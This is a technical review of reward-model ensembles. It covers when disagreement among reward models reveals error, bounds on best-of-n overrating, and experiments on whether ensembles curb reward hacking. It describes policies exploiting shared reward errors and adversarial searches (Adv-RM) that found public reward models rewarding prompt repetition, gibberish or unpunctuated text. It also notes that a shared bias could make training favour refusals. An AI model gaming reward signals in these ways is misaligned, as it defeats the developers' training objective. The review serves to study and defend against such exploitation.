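The same trade-off occurs with yes-or-no verdicts. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) consider two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims and they disagree about 14%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both accept 5% and they disagree about only 5%. Errors that disagreement can't reveal are then ten times as common, while disagreements are rarer.

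### What disagreement proves

Disagreement proves that at least one member is wrong and sets a minimum size for the error. If two members score a response 2.1 and 1.1 on a common scale, at least one must be off by 0.5 or more, whatever the true score is. If they rank two responses in opposite orders, at least one has made a mistake, even if their scales differ.

Eaton and colleagues' identity for two models follows from a more general one, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 and which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend to other measures of error. With $\bar r$ for the average score,

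$$(\bar r - r^*)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_i (r_i - r^*)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. This holds for each response, without any assumption about correlations. In the earlier example, the scores were 2.1, 1.3 and 1.1, and the true score was 1.0. The members' average squared error is 0.437 and their disagreement is 0.187. The difference is 0.25, which is the squared error of the average score, 1.5.

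A developer who doesn't know the true score can compute only the disagreement, 0.187. Since the squared error of the average cannot be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least 0.187. The identity sets no upper limit. Disagreement would be 0.187 whether the true score were 1.5, which would make the average exactly right, or 6.5, which would give the average a squared error of 25.

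Wood and colleagues argue against trying to maximise disagreement. Suppose, for example, that a developer adds independent random noise with variance 1 to every score in the four-member ensemble with a correlation of 0.5. Expected disagreement triples to 1.125, but the error variance of the average also rises, from 0.625 to 0.875. For right-or-wrong decisions, Wood and colleagues found that the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer. In a two-to-one vote, for instance, the outvoted member may be the only one that is wrong or the only one that is right.

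### Why scores cannot reveal shared error

Using the formulas to find the error of the average requires values for $s$ and $\rho$, which depend on the true scores. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation on the members' scores can get around this. Let $h$ be any function of the response that averages to zero over the responses to a prompt. Add $h$ to the true objective and subtract it from every member's error. Each member's score is then

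$$(r^* + h) + (e_i - h) = r^* + e_i = r_i,$$

exactly as before. Any statistic computed from the scores also stays the same, including their average, minimum, disagreement and correlations. But the error of the average has changed by $-h$, which can be as large as we like.

Here is an example with three members and two equally common responses, one padded and one plain.

| | Padded answer | Plain answer |
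|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 |
| True score if people like the padding | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Members' errors in that case | +0.1, −0.1, 0 | −0.1, +0.1, 0 |
| True score if people dislike the padding | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Members' errors in that case | +1.1, +0.9, +1.0 | −1.1, −0.9, −1.0 |

The function $h$ is −1 for the padded answer and +1 for the plain one. The members agree closely and all score the padded answer higher, whether or not people like padding. This is the right choice if people do like it, but the user loses a point if they don't. Adding a hundred more members that score answers the same way would not show which case is real.

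In the T5 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 76% of the variation in scores was common to all the models with different pretraining seeds. As a share of the variance in one model's scores, the error variance of a five-model average would be about 0.05 if that common part were entirely quality, and about 0.81 if it were entirely shared error. Expected disagreement is 0.19 in both cases, so disagreement cannot distinguish them. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons rules out the second case for ordinary responses, but that evidence comes from human labels, not from the scores.

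*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) showed the same thing with real data, although its models were simulating survey respondents instead of scoring text. Six language models estimated how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. For each answer option, Zerhoudi used the real survey results from seven countries to calculate the models' average error, then subtracted it from all six models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error in those five countries fell by a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement did not change, because every model's estimate had moved by the same amount.

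About 58% of the error variance in this study was common to all six models. Most of that common error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement was also a better guide to validity for these comparisons, where an invalid estimate had higher disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single countries. For reward models too, the shared errors that matter are those that vary between responses.

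The problem also appears in ordinary regression. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimation, describes an ensemble of neural networks whose predictions were systematically biased. The ensemble's estimates understated the uncertainty due to limited knowledge and counted the bias as noise in the data, although the data contained almost no noise.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

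Afrin and Shihab's argument allows $h$ to be anything. It shows that the scores cannot rule out a large shared error, not that one is likely. Anyone willing to assume more about the errors can learn more from the scores.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that the scores of several AI judges reflect true quality and a few hidden confounders, such as length or style. Suppose four judges all respond to quality, but two also favour long answers and the other two favour short ones. Judges with the same bias will agree more than quality alone can explain, and a statistical procedure can use this extra agreement to separate length from quality without any labels. For normally distributed scores, their theorem requires each factor to have a pattern of sensitivities across the judges that is orthogonal to the patterns for the other factors. A bias that affects every judge equally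 breaks this condition if the judges also respond equally to quality, because the two patterns are then identical. Reward models fine-tuned from one base model on the same comparisons could easily have such a bias.

Even when the procedure separates the factors, it has to identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually choose the factor that explains the most shared variation, which works as long as quality affects the scores more than any bias does. When that is doubtful, they suggest checking against a small set of human ratings. Their method reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. Afrin and Shihab tried it on a harder problem, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions. It picked a correct answer 9.2% of the time, against 10.0% for the plain average, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The model that wrote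 the answers was small and rarely got one right, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues use logic to find some shared errors without labels. They gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In the researchers' illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. These six contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. The check misses the other four errors because at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent.

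In tests on 15 models, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes. The same check would not work directly on a reward model that gives each response a single score, because those scores cannot produce contradictory rankings of two responses. The check would need another rule, for example that two paraphrases of an answer should get the same score, but a reward model that consistently preferred padding would still satisfy that rule.

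### Choosing the best of many responses

The variance formulas describe errors on typical responses, but best-of-n favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Let $v$ be the error variance of the ensemble's average score. If errors are light-tailed, which means that large ones are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$, Afrin and Shihab's bounds are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log n}.$$

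Overstatement is how much the ensemble overrates the chosen response, excluding any offset for the prompt. Regret here is how far the chosen response falls short of the best of the $n$ responses.

The first bound holds because the chosen response's error is at most the largest of the $n$ errors, and the expected value of that largest error is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. The second holds because the chosen response scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its error must exceed the best response's error by at least the quality it lacks. That difference in error is at most the largest error minus the smallest.

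The table gives the bound on overstatement, in units of the standard deviation of one member's errors.

| Responses drawn | Four members, correlation 0 | Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | Four members, correlation 0.5 | Four members, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 3.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 3.72 | 4.16 | 5.06 |

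The bound grows slowly with $n$ and depends strongly on the correlation between members' errors. Four members with independent errors have the same bound after a million draws as an infinitely large ensemble with an error correlation of 0.5 has after a thousand.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bounds. In one example, true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, and true scores have a variance of 1. For four members with a correlation of 0.5, best-of-16 then gives an average overstatement of 0.87, compared with a bound of 1.86, and a regret of 0.38, compared with a bound of 3.72. At a correlation of 0.9, overstatement rises to 1.18 and regret to 0.49, even though disagreement is only a fifth as large. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of draws, and regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. They also tested two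 real reward models on 120 prompts, treating a stronger reward model's scores as the true scores. With 32 responses per prompt, the largest error in the two models' mean score averaged 1.02, compared with a bound of 2.20.

The simulated errors only slow progress, like the random noise that Gao and colleagues described, because they are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Errors need not meet either condition. In the example with padded answers, if people dislike padding, the errors are higher for worse answers, and best-of-n picks the worse answer whenever both are available.

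Rare, large errors cause a different problem, because their variance is too small to use as $v$. Suppose an ensemble overrates one response in 1,000 by 30 points and is accurate about the rest. Its error variance is only about 0.9, which gives a bound of 3.5 for 1,000 draws. But a set of 1,000 responses includes at least one of the overrated ones 63% of the time, so the expected overstatement is about 19. The theorem still holds, but $v$ has to be large enough to cover the tail of the distribution. For these errors it must be about 65, which makes the bound about 30.

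Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the same distinction for policies trained with a KL penalty. They showed that if errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the ideal policy reach arbitrarily high true value. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warned that future ones might not be, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

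Afrin and Shihab's bounds also cover searches that use earlier scores to choose which responses to try next, as long as the errors stay light-tailed and average zero given the search history. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the whole ensemble overrates.

### What a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a related result about training a policy on the average of $J$ reward models. They assume scores are bounded and the members are independent draws from one training recipe. As $J$ grows, the true value of the ideal policy for this average approaches that of a policy trained on the recipe's average member, which gives each response a score of $r^* + c$. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$, so halving it takes four times as many members. If the average member is unbiased,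 the limit is the policy that the true objective would produce. Any bias other than a constant for each prompt remains however many members the developer adds.

The harm depends on the size of the bias and on the KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the change in true value from training on a reward $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

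The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. Training therefore helps only if it tends to make better responses more common.

In this example, a good response has a true score of 1, a bad one has a true score of 0, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every member overrates the bad response by 1.5. The members' average score is 1 for the good response and 1.5 for the bad one, so training with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies their probabilities by 0.76 and 1.24, respectively. The table shows how often the resulting policy gives the good response.

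| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Trained on the true objective | Trained on an unlimited ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | under 1% |

The shared error multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{1.5/\lambda}$, which is 4.5 for the strongest penalty in the table, 403 for the middle one and about 3.3 million for the weakest. A shared error of 0.5 would not reverse the order of the two responses, and the policy would still improve, producing the good response 62% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 88% with $\lambda = 0.25$. A biased ensemble can therefore still be useful if its shared errors are smaller than the differences in quality that matter.

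A weak penalty also makes the guarantee for ensembles of limited size less useful. The bound includes a constant that can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $B$ is the largest absolute score. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, this constant can reach about 7 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 12,000 when $\lambda = 0.25$.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test the theorem by training on ensembles. The theorem also applies to the exact solution of the penalised objective, which real training may not reach. On a safety task with a single reward model, the best possible gain in reward within their KL range was 2.76. Best-of-n achieved 2.72, but their best PPO run achieved 2.08.

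The reward is underspecified if raters compare refusals only with other refusals and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. Adding one point to every refusal's score and subtracting one from every helpful answer's score leaves the training loss unchanged, but refusals now score two points too high relative to helpful answers. If the size and direction of this error vary at random between training runs, the ensemble members will disagree about refusals, and averaging their scores will reduce the error. If the training recipe always favours refusals by two points, the members will agree, and with $\lambda = 0.25$, training against even an infinitely large ensemble will raise the odds of a refusal by a factor of about 3,000 compared with training on the true objective.

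## Does disagreement predict error in practice?

Scores alone cannot reveal an error that every reward model shares, but disagreement could still predict error well if most mistakes differ between models. Experiments with image classifiers suggested that it might. In reward models, disagreement predicts error only weakly on ordinary responses, but much more strongly on responses found by searching for cases where the models' scores differ.

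### Estimating error without labels

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two networks gave different labels to the same test image. This count can be made without knowing the correct labels. If each network is wrong about 10% of images, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they make mistakes on different images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

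In one test, the networks learned from 10,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the two networks trained on separate images and had different starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement 34.8%. When they trained on the same images and differed only in starting weights, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%. The near match in the second case is surprising because one might expect networks trained on the same images to make the same mistakes.

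Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate between two networks equals the error rate of a single network, on average, if the networks' votes are calibrated. Suppose we train 100 networks and look at all the images that 80 of them label "cat" and 20 label "dog". The votes are calibrated if 80% of those images really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks disagree about such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.2 on the cats and 0.8 on the dogs, which averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only 60% of the images were cats, the error rate would rise to 0.44 but the disagreement rate would stay at 0.32.

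The proof concerns totals over a whole test set. On many individual images, the chance of disagreement is well above or below the chance of error, and these differences cancel out. Disagreement can therefore give a good estimate of the overall error rate but may still fail to identify which cases are wrong.

### When calibration fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ordinary test images, and was worse still on images from another source. The theory is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged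 the circularity as a caveat in the final version of their paper.

The observed link between disagreement and error is more reliable than the theory meant to explain it. In Kirsch and Gal's own tests, error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and calibration did not explain why. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, found that agreement between networks ranked performance almost perfectly on microscope images of cells, with a rank correlation of 0.979, even though calibration was very poor. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.926, on drawings and other renditions of everyday objects, where calibration was much better.

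Accuracy estimates can be in the right order and still all be too high. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that methods that estimate accuracy without labels usually overestimate it, and that the overestimate grows with the true error. The paper instead searches for a second classifier that agrees with the one being evaluated on familiar data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. The resulting upper limit on error held in practically every test, although the proof depends on an assumption about how large the true error can be.

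Noise in human comparisons is another reason reward models' disagreement doesn't match their error. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, two perfect reward models never disagree, yet each has a measured error of 25%. For the models' votes to be calibrated, they would have to split 75 to 25 on every pair, but models that have learned which response people usually prefer all choose that response. The largest T5 reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern. They got about 29% of human comparisons wrong but disagreed with one another on only 14% to 22% of summary pairs, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

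### Noise in the labels and ignorance in the model

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because people disagree about the comparison, or because the model was trained on too little relevant data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data reduces only the epistemic kind, so a developer deciding which comparisons to pay for needs to tell the two apart.

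An ensemble offers a way to do this. Let $p_i$ be member $i$'s predicted probability that a person prefers response A, and $\bar p$ the average over $J$ members. The total uncertainty about the label then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first part is the doubt within each member, which stands for noise. The second is the disagreement between members, which stands for ignorance.

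| Three members' predictions | Total uncertainty | Doubt within members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the first two rows, but only the second suggests that the models would learn much from a human answer. The split works only if the members cover the range of plausible answers. If people prefer A half the time, all three members in the last row are wrong, but their disagreement is still zero.

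Kirsch and Gal point out that counting differing votes, as Jiang and colleagues did, does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Two members that predict 0.51 and 0.49 vote for different responses even though their predictions are almost identical.

### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues used the quantity in the last column of the table to choose video clips for their raters, with mixed results compared with choosing at random. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the outcome as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. The test conditions suited the method because each reward model learned from scratch and the labels, which came from a program that knew the true reward, had no noise.

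Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on text, where it could save a lot of human work. They estimated that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. They built each member of their ensemble from the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. Each member's scoring layer started from its own random values, and fine-tuning adjusted the whole network. Each member also had its own sample of the data, in which every comparison had a 50% chance of counting double and a 50% chance of being left out.

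The comparisons came from the summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, with the human answers hidden until the algorithm asked for them. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one, until it had 4,096. Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing:

- take the comparison whose average prediction is closest to 50%;
- take the one with the largest disagreement between members;
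- pick a member at random and take the one to which it gives the highest reward.

With a 417-million-parameter model and five training seeds, none of the rules gave significantly better accuracy than choosing comparisons at random. The first rule has an obvious weakness, since it favours comparisons on which people are split. The second rule's failure was more surprising, because disagreement between models is supposed to filter out such comparisons.

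This could have happened for several reasons. The comparisons might all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule for choosing among them could help. The pool also contained only existing pairs of summaries, and training on new pairs written to make the models disagree might have helped more. Or disagreement might have been a poor predictor of error.

### Testing disagreement against known errors

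To check the last possibility, Gleave and Irving built a simulated labeller. They trained a reward model on the full human dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew labels at random from them. If the labeller gave response A a 70% chance, A won 70% of the time, so the noise in every comparison was known exactly. They then trained ensembles on a subset of this data. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's average prediction was from the labeller's probability and how much the members disagreed.

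The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 members. It also rose modestly with model size. Giving members different samples of the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With a correlation of 0.36, disagreement predicts error somewhat better than chance. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution after a suitable rescaling, then of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error 62% of the time. Under the same assumption, a developer who checked the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would find about a quarter of the largest 10% of errors, compared with a tenth by chance. These figures may be optimistic for real use, because the simulated labeller had learned from human data and any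 mistake it had picked up counted as the truth.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs less data because it stays close to that network, but this leaves little room for members to differ. They suggested pretraining several language models, or finding a way to imitate an ensemble of thousands using little compute. They did not repeat the experiment with separately pretrained members to test their explanation.

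Later evidence supports part of this explanation. In the T5 experiment, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than those that shared one, though disagreement is a useful warning only if it falls on the responses the models misjudge. Other results fit it less well. Jiang and colleagues found that when two image classifiers were fine-tuned from one pretrained network, their disagreement rate was still close to their error rate on most kinds of unfamiliar image, and often closer than for pairs trained from scratch. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, cites several later studies that needed fewer labels when they chose comparisons according to uncertainty. Some of these studies trained only small output networks on top of a single language model, so their ensemble members shared even more than Gleave and Irving's did.

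A simulation suggests that low diversity cannot be the whole explanation. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers that choose between two labels. Each classifier's score combined the correct answer, ambiguity common to all the classifiers, and its own independent noise, which was larger for some cases than others. The classifiers were therefore as diverse as their noise could make them. The task was to choose which 10% of the cases a reviewer should check.

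Ranking cases by disagreement found 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than ranking them by how close the average prediction was to 50%. The gap was widest in large ensembles. Averaging over many members removes most of the independent noise, so the remaining errors come mainly from ambiguity that affects every member equally. This ambiguity pulls the average towards 50% but creates no disagreement. Combining the two signals found at most 3.7 percentage points more of the errors than using the average prediction alone.

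These were artificial classifiers, and the result may not carry over to a policy in training. Training pushes the policy toward responses that score far above the alternatives, which makes the average prediction look confident. Disagreement may then be a more useful signal than that confidence.

### Far from the training data

Optimisation leads a policy to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons, so an uncertainty estimate should grow with distance from the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives some reason to expect this from separately trained networks. It examined 1,000 training runs on ImageNet, a large image collection. On ordinary test images, the runs differed in accuracy by about as much as chance alone would produce, but on unfamiliar kinds of image the differences were much larger and were not explained by chance.

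The members of an ensemble can nevertheless agree about a feature that is absent from their training data. Suppose each member scores a response with a weighted sum of two features, relevance and flattery, and no response in the training data contains flattery. The human comparisons then have no effect on the flattery weight. Many training recipes include a penalty that pulls unused weights towards zero, so every member ends up with a flattery weight of zero. The members then agree that even extreme flattery makes no difference to the score, but this agreement comes from the penalty rather than from any human judgement.

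*RewardUQ* includes the common remedy of pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting values instead of towards zero. Members that started with flattery weights of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 would keep them, so their highest and lowest scores for a response with ten units of flattery would be 11 points apart.

A Bayesian linear layer measures distance from the data more directly, without an ensemble. Let $z$ be the list of features that the language model extracts from a prompt and response. The uncertainty of the score is

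$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ here sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before seeing data. With $\lambda = 1$ and 100 comparisons that each differ by one unit of relevance, a response with one unit of relevance has an uncertainty of 0.10. One unit of flattery gives an uncertainty of 1, and ten units give 10.

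The distance depends on the language model's features, so if the model represents a flattering response exactly as it represents a relevant one, the uncertainty is 0.10 for both. This may help explain why the choice of starting model mattered so much in *RewardUQ*. The study compared the Bayesian layer with three other methods: an ensemble of small output networks on a fixed language model, an ensemble that fine-tunes a small set of added weights for each member, and repeated scoring with parts of the network switched off at random. The study's metric rewarded confident correct predictions on RewardBench and penalised confident wrong ones.

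The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. Model size and the starting model affected the results more than the choice of method did. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, and did worse than the other methods when it had not. The study involved no policy training, so it doesn't show which estimate would stay accurate as a policy moves away from the data.

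In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used responses with numerical ratings and a reward model that predicts a range of likely ratings for each response instead of a single one. They adjusted the ranges on held-out data until 90% of the ratings fell inside. A wide range marks an unreliable score. They compared methods by the average squared error on the half of the test responses that each method marked as most reliable.

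| Dataset | Random half, no estimate | Switching off parts at random | Ensemble | Predicted ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 1.481 | 0.949 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The ensemble's trusted half had 29% to 68% less error than a random half scored by a single model. Some of that gain probably comes from averaging the members' scores, which reduces error even without selection. The predicted ranges did best on all three datasets, but their guarantee holds only if new responses resemble the held-out data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become unreliable when policy training changes the responses. They present the method as a defence against reward hacking, but their reported experiments use fixed test sets and no policy training.

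### Searching for responses that split the models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested disagreement on responses that a policy had learned to produce for the test. They labeled comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and used them to train two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On the policy's responses, where the two models disagreed much more, the correlation was −0.70.

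The second figure needs care because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the plain spread of the scores and a weighted difference between them, so part of the correlation may come from the second model's low scores. They concluded that high disagreement is a useful sign of a bad response, but that differences between low levels of disagreement are mostly noise. For this reason, they doubted the value of penalising disagreement throughout training.

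Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find responses that a target reward model overrates. The policy earns

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as the target's score $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt. Here $r_2$ is the second reward model's score, and $\lambda$ is a weight of about 10. The large weight is needed because two models can disagree about how good a good response is. Suppose the two models score one response 4 and 1, and another 1 and −1, where 0 is average. With equal weights the first response wins by 3 to 2, although both models rate it above average. With $\lambda = 10$, the second wins by 11 to −6.

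Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 93% of attacks were strict successes after the researchers filtered out responses with only moderate disagreement. Without the filter the figure was 73%, and in the version with equal weights it was 16%. Searching for the largest gap between two reward models therefore found mostly acceptable responses, and a very low score from one of them was a much better sign of error. Optimising a policy against the target for three times as long as was useful produced strict successes only 3% of the time.

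They also attacked three leading public reward models, using a different reward model as the second opinion in each case. The table gives the share of attacks in which a judge preferred the ordinary response that the target had scored lower.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
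| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the larger Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly to Skywork and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so these errors were largely specific to one model, and a second reward model can expose errors of this kind.

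These percentages are the share of the responses found by the search that were actually bad. They are not detection rates, which would measure the share of all bad responses, including those from normal training, that disagreement catches.

The attacks were still useful for repairing the target reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected responses, without human labels, and retrained the target. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before they got worse, though this took about three times as much computing. RewardBench accuracy barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

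After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. It could never have found a bad response that both reward models scored highly, because a high score from the second model would have removed most of the searching policy's reward.

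## Does optimising against several reward models prevent reward hacking?

Training a policy against several reward models usually delays reward hacking, and in some experiments the true score never declined over the range tested. In other experiments, some hacking persisted with every ensemble tested. The benefit seems to depend more on how much the models differ than on the rule that combines their scores.

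### Rules for combining scores

Most experiments use one of four rules. The combined score can be the mean of the members' scores, their median, their minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues set the penalty equal to the standard deviation of the members' scores. Coste and colleagues use the variance, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_i r_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

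Each rule can select a different response. In this invented example, three members score four responses to one prompt, and each rule's winner is in bold.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 10 | **4.0** | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.32 |
| B | −2, 5, 5 | 2.7 | **5.0** | −2.0 | −0.63 |
| C | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **1.5** | 1.52 |
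| D | 1, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | **1.59** |

A has the highest mean only because one member gives it 10. If that score is wrong, using the mean rewards the error, but if it is the only score that correctly identifies an excellent answer, the other three rules reject that answer. The 10 does not affect the median, but neither does the −2 that one member gives B.

A practical drawback of the variance penalty is that the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. With $\lambda = 0.5$, D beats C by 2.0 to 1.6. If we double every score, which changes no member's ranking, the variances quadruple and C beats D by 3.2 to 2.0. The standard deviation only doubles, so the penalty in the table's last column gives the same winner at any scale.

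Taking the minimum needs no tuning, but it gives a noisier estimate. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the error of the mean has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum is also too low by 1.16 on average, which is harmless if the bias is the same for every response. Cautious rules are therefore worth the extra noise only when the members disagree more about overrated responses than about others.

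No rule in the table reduces a shared error, which raises the combined score by the same amount under all four.

### Tests with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of whether ensembles reduce reward hacking in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the researchers labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped at random, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

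Each ensemble was a finetune ensemble: its five reward models started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty.

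Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) finished with a gold score about 30% above the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the advantage was about 75%. In the noisy setting, the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule but not with the other two.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Win rates don't depend on it. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty. The final win rate was therefore almost the same under all three rules, even though the gold score had started to fall under only one of them. Ensembles of larger models did better, with win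 rates of 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty when each model had 1.3 billion parameters.

The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. This table shows how often the final policy beat one trained on a single reward model when the labels were noisy.

| Size of each member | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 50.8% | 59.0% |
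| 1.3 billion parameters | 56.2% | 63.1% |

This may be because a policy that trains on the mean can drift towards responses like A in the example above, where one member's high score outweighs the others' lower scores. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

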